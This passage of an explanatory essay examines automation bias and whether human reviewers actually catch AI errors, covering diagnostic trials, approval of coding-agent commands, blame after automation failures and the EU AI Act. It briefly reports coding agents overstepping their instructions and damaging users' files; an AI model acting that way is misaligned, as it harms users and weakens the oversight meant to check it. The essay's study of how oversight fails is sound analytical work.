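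Online workers have little at stake, and the effect may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four of the latter used experts on tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also used such experts, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely too much on this pattern, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

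*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from specialists in real clinics who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes from specialists who had not. A computer program could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the specialists were not simply copying the chatbot, but does not show how well they would have caught its errors.

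### Answering first and warning lights

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 US clinicians and a version of the language model GPT-4 that compared the clinician's diagnosis with its own. Clinicians who answered first scored 82% overall after seeing the AI's analysis, and those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

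This experiment tested performance with good advice. The AI alone scored close to 90%, and the researchers planted no errors, so clinicians mostly gained by following it. Answering before seeing the advice might still protect people when the advice is bad, but participants in the aircraft and tumor-cell experiments also answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers.

In the trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis also tended to repeat clinicians' diagnoses when it received them first. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This repetition makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, so a system of this kind should make its own diagnosis before it receives the clinician's.

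A warning about particular answers has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the group that ran the ChatGPT trial gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' judgments. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or large.

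The physicians received both warnings together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because general warnings did little in the older experiments. But the light is also advice from a machine, and if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will turn green beside a wrong answer and give the physician another reason to accept it.

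### Approving what an AI agent does

An *AI agent* carries out a task itself, for example by running commands on a user's computer. Many agents keep a *human in the loop* by asking a person to approve a risky step before it takes effect. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

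Most of these requests are probably safe, so high approval rates alone do not prove carelessness. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

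An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default in place of human approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. The drop from 17% to 5% might partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly see more requests. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated check missed 17%. Anthropic warned then that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

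According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off approval requests or told the AI agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Because the analysis covers only cases that went wrong, it does not show how often approval works.

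OpenAI has reported that users of its coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

There is still little independent evidence that people review less closely as requests accumulate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), an exploratory study of developers, lists this as a hypothesis for future research. The best measurement of the decline so far comes from a company that sells the agent.

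## The human reviewer as a check and as the accountable party

Organizations that make a person approve an AI system's output usually expect that person to catch the system's errors and to answer for any that get through. Both expectations depend on how likely the person is to notice an error.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

An error does damage only if the system makes it and the reviewer then misses it:

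uncaught errors = *f* × *m*

Here *f* is how often the system fails, and *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses a failure. An easy mistake is to set *m* to the rate at which competent people miss such problems when they work alone.

In the 1999 flight experiment, students without the decision aid missed an average of 0.18 of six critical events, or 3%. For students with the aid, these were the six events in every hundred that it failed to announce. A planner using the 3% rate would therefore expect 6 × 0.03 = 0.18 uncaught errors per hundred events. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, about 14 times as many, because their miss rate *m* was 41%.

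The forecast goes wrong because it assumes the person and the machine are independent safeguards, like two smoke detectors that each work equally well whether or not the other does. In practice, people shift their attention to other tasks once a machine seems to be doing the job.

The lesson for AI review is to measure *m* while people are using the system, on cases where the system has failed. The factor of 14 does not carry over, because it is so large only because the students could spot nearly every event on their own. If doctors working alone would miss 30% of the tumors that an AI system overlooks, using the system could multiply their misses by at most 3.3, at which point they would miss every one. The ratio would look better than in the flight experiment even if the doctors missed far more.

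An AI system and its reviewer can also both fail because the case itself is hard. The experiment excluded this cause, since the students without the aid showed that the unannounced events were easy to see. But a blurred scan or an ambiguous document may lead to errors by both the AI system and the reviewer, even if the reviewer is paying full attention.

Measured failure rates vary widely. In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers let the dangerous command through, while West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of trials with wrong advice. The tasks and the ways of counting differ too much to use either figure as a general estimate.

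### When deferring is right

People who defer to a more accurate system are often making the best choice open to them. A reviewer can also do harm by overriding an output that was right. If all errors are equally bad, review improves results only when

*f* × *c* > (1 − *f*) × *o*

where *c* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a failure and *o* the chance that the reviewer replaces a right output with a wrong one. Suppose that a system is right 99% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. Review then does more harm than good if the reviewer wrongly overrides more than about one right output in 200. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a mistaken override, the limit rises to about one in ten.

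In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored lower with the AI system's help than the system scored alone, so on average they lost points by departing from its answers. The trial used written cases, however, so the clinicians could not contribute what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

Overrides have also done harm outside the laboratory. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence on American judges who receive a computer's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges in several places often overrode recommendations to release people, which raised the number in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer is not a reliable remedy, because in some experiments explanations made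 people trust wrong recommendations more.

The flight experiment itself partly supports deference, since over all 100 events the students with the aid did better than those without it. The abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

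This is a good defense of the reviewer who defers, but it undermines the case for counting that reviewer as a safeguard. If reviewers should nearly always accept the output, their approval adds almost no protection, and whoever deploys the system has to show that it is safe enough without their review.

The argument for deferring is also weaker where reviewers have information that the system lacks. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. According to Green, an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on such erroneous scores suggests that people are better able to override them when they have experience making the decision without the automated system.

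### Blame and control

Blaming a reviewer for an uncaught error is fair only if the reviewer had a real chance to detect and prevent it. That chance depends heavily on employers, who set the caseload and deadlines, and on designers, who decide what information appears on the screen. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people from careful scrutiny toward routine acceptance.

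Suppose an employer assigns a reviewer 200 cases in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The reviewer can properly check only 48. By setting that caseload, the employer has decided that about three-quarters of the cases will not be properly checked, whoever signs them off.

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

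One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tanks. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

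A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's own system was in control. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had given her a job much like the one in the gauge experiments. She had to watch for rare failures of a system that mostly worked while also, according to the NTSB's preliminary report on the crash (2018), monitoring diagnostic messages on a center dashboard screen and tagging events for later review.

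Elish accepts that operators can share the blame for an accident. In the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Elish accepts that they had enough time and knowledge to recover. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up, and nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Certification rules treated the autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so a bad handover counted as a failure by the pilots alone.

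Blame does not always fall on the operator. In six known cases in the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave a patient a massive overdose while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators and the press blamed the software. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public.

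These few well-known accidents show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. Elish also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. The argument is still useful to investigators. When a reviewer has missed an error, they can ask whether another competent person with the same screen, caseload and deadline would probably have caught it.

### Whether accountability makes people check

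Employers might reply that people check more carefully when they know they will answer for mistakes. Some evidence supports this. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students who felt they could hand responsibility for the monitoring tasks to the aid made more omission and commission errors.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduced errors among 181 participants. People made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for how fast they responded. An employer who tracks cases completed per hour may therefore get no extra care from reviewers by calling them accountable.

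A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a decision aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students made more identification errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable. This suggests that accountable students were less inclined to follow a poor aid.

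In their 1998 study with the false fire warning, however, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on performance. When they reanalyzed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the sense of accountability may not be the cause, since a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. The imposed accountability may have had little effect because professional pilots already know that they answer for their flights.

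Accountability probably helps most when checking is easy and people have been neglecting it. The students in the flight simulations could verify a directive by looking at another part of the screen. A reviewer who has two minutes for a ten-minute check cannot complete it, even under threat of discipline, and may reject more outputs without examining them to avoid blame.

Even when blame makes people more careful, it can still be unfair. A reviewer who had the time and information to check the AI's output but chose not to has failed at the job. If the employer's schedule made checking impossible, the employer should be held responsible.

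### Making institutions prove that review works

Governments have written human review into many rules without testing it. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone approve each decision with a click. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

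Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies assume. Second, the promise of review therefore makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and, when something goes wrong, shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who used it.

Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a crime he had not committed. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had also said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Even excellent reviewers are not enough with such a tool. If investigators rejected nine out of ten false matches and accepted every true one, they would still accept about ten false matches for every four true ones.

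In place of a general rule that a human must be involved, Green proposes two steps before an agency may use an algorithm for important decisions:

1. The agency explains in writing why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and why this algorithm is reliable enough. It also provides evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would do the work.
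2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The agency would also keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm after adopting it. If harm followed, the debate would begin with whether the agency should have adopted the system rather than whether one employee was alert enough.

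An agency could gather part of this evidence by planting known errors among reviewers' ordinary cases. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual.

Under Green's proposal, an agency without good evidence that people and the algorithm work well together would normally leave the decision to people alone, even though people may do worse without the algorithm. The students in the flight experiment did worse overall without the aid. A fair test would therefore compare the person alone, the system alone and the two together.

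Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a measure Green considers worth testing. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreement harder and so could lead reviewers to accept more errors. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers let more errors through when they had to type a correction for each figure they rejected.

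### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must also enable those people to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and to disregard or override that output.

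Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because teaching people about it only partly protected students and did not protect airline crews. A company could warn every reviewer about over-reliance and still not know how many errors they miss. The broader requirement of effective oversight could justify asking the company for that number, but Article 14 does not set a figure.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people working separately may do better than the pairs of students and pilots in the earlier experiments, who worked as crews.

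None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm VdA, these requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028.

### Keeping review without relying on it

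None of this is a reason to remove the reviewer. The students in the flight experiment noticed more than half of the events that the aid failed to announce, all of which would have gone unanswered with nobody watching. A person can also consider facts that the system never received. Green doubts that review catches many errors, but still does not want algorithms to act alone, and argues that decisions calling for ethical judgment about an individual need a human.

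The danger is that an organization may accept a less accurate system because a reviewer is there. Suppose an agency will tolerate one uncaught error per 1,000 cases. Without reviewers, it would need a system that is wrong no more than once in 1,000 cases. If it assumes that reviewers miss only 3% of errors, it can accept a system that is wrong once in 30. If they actually miss 41%, as the students did, nearly 14 errors per 1,000 cases will get through. The public would then be worse off than with the more accurate system and no reviewers, even though the reviewers would be catching most of the errors.
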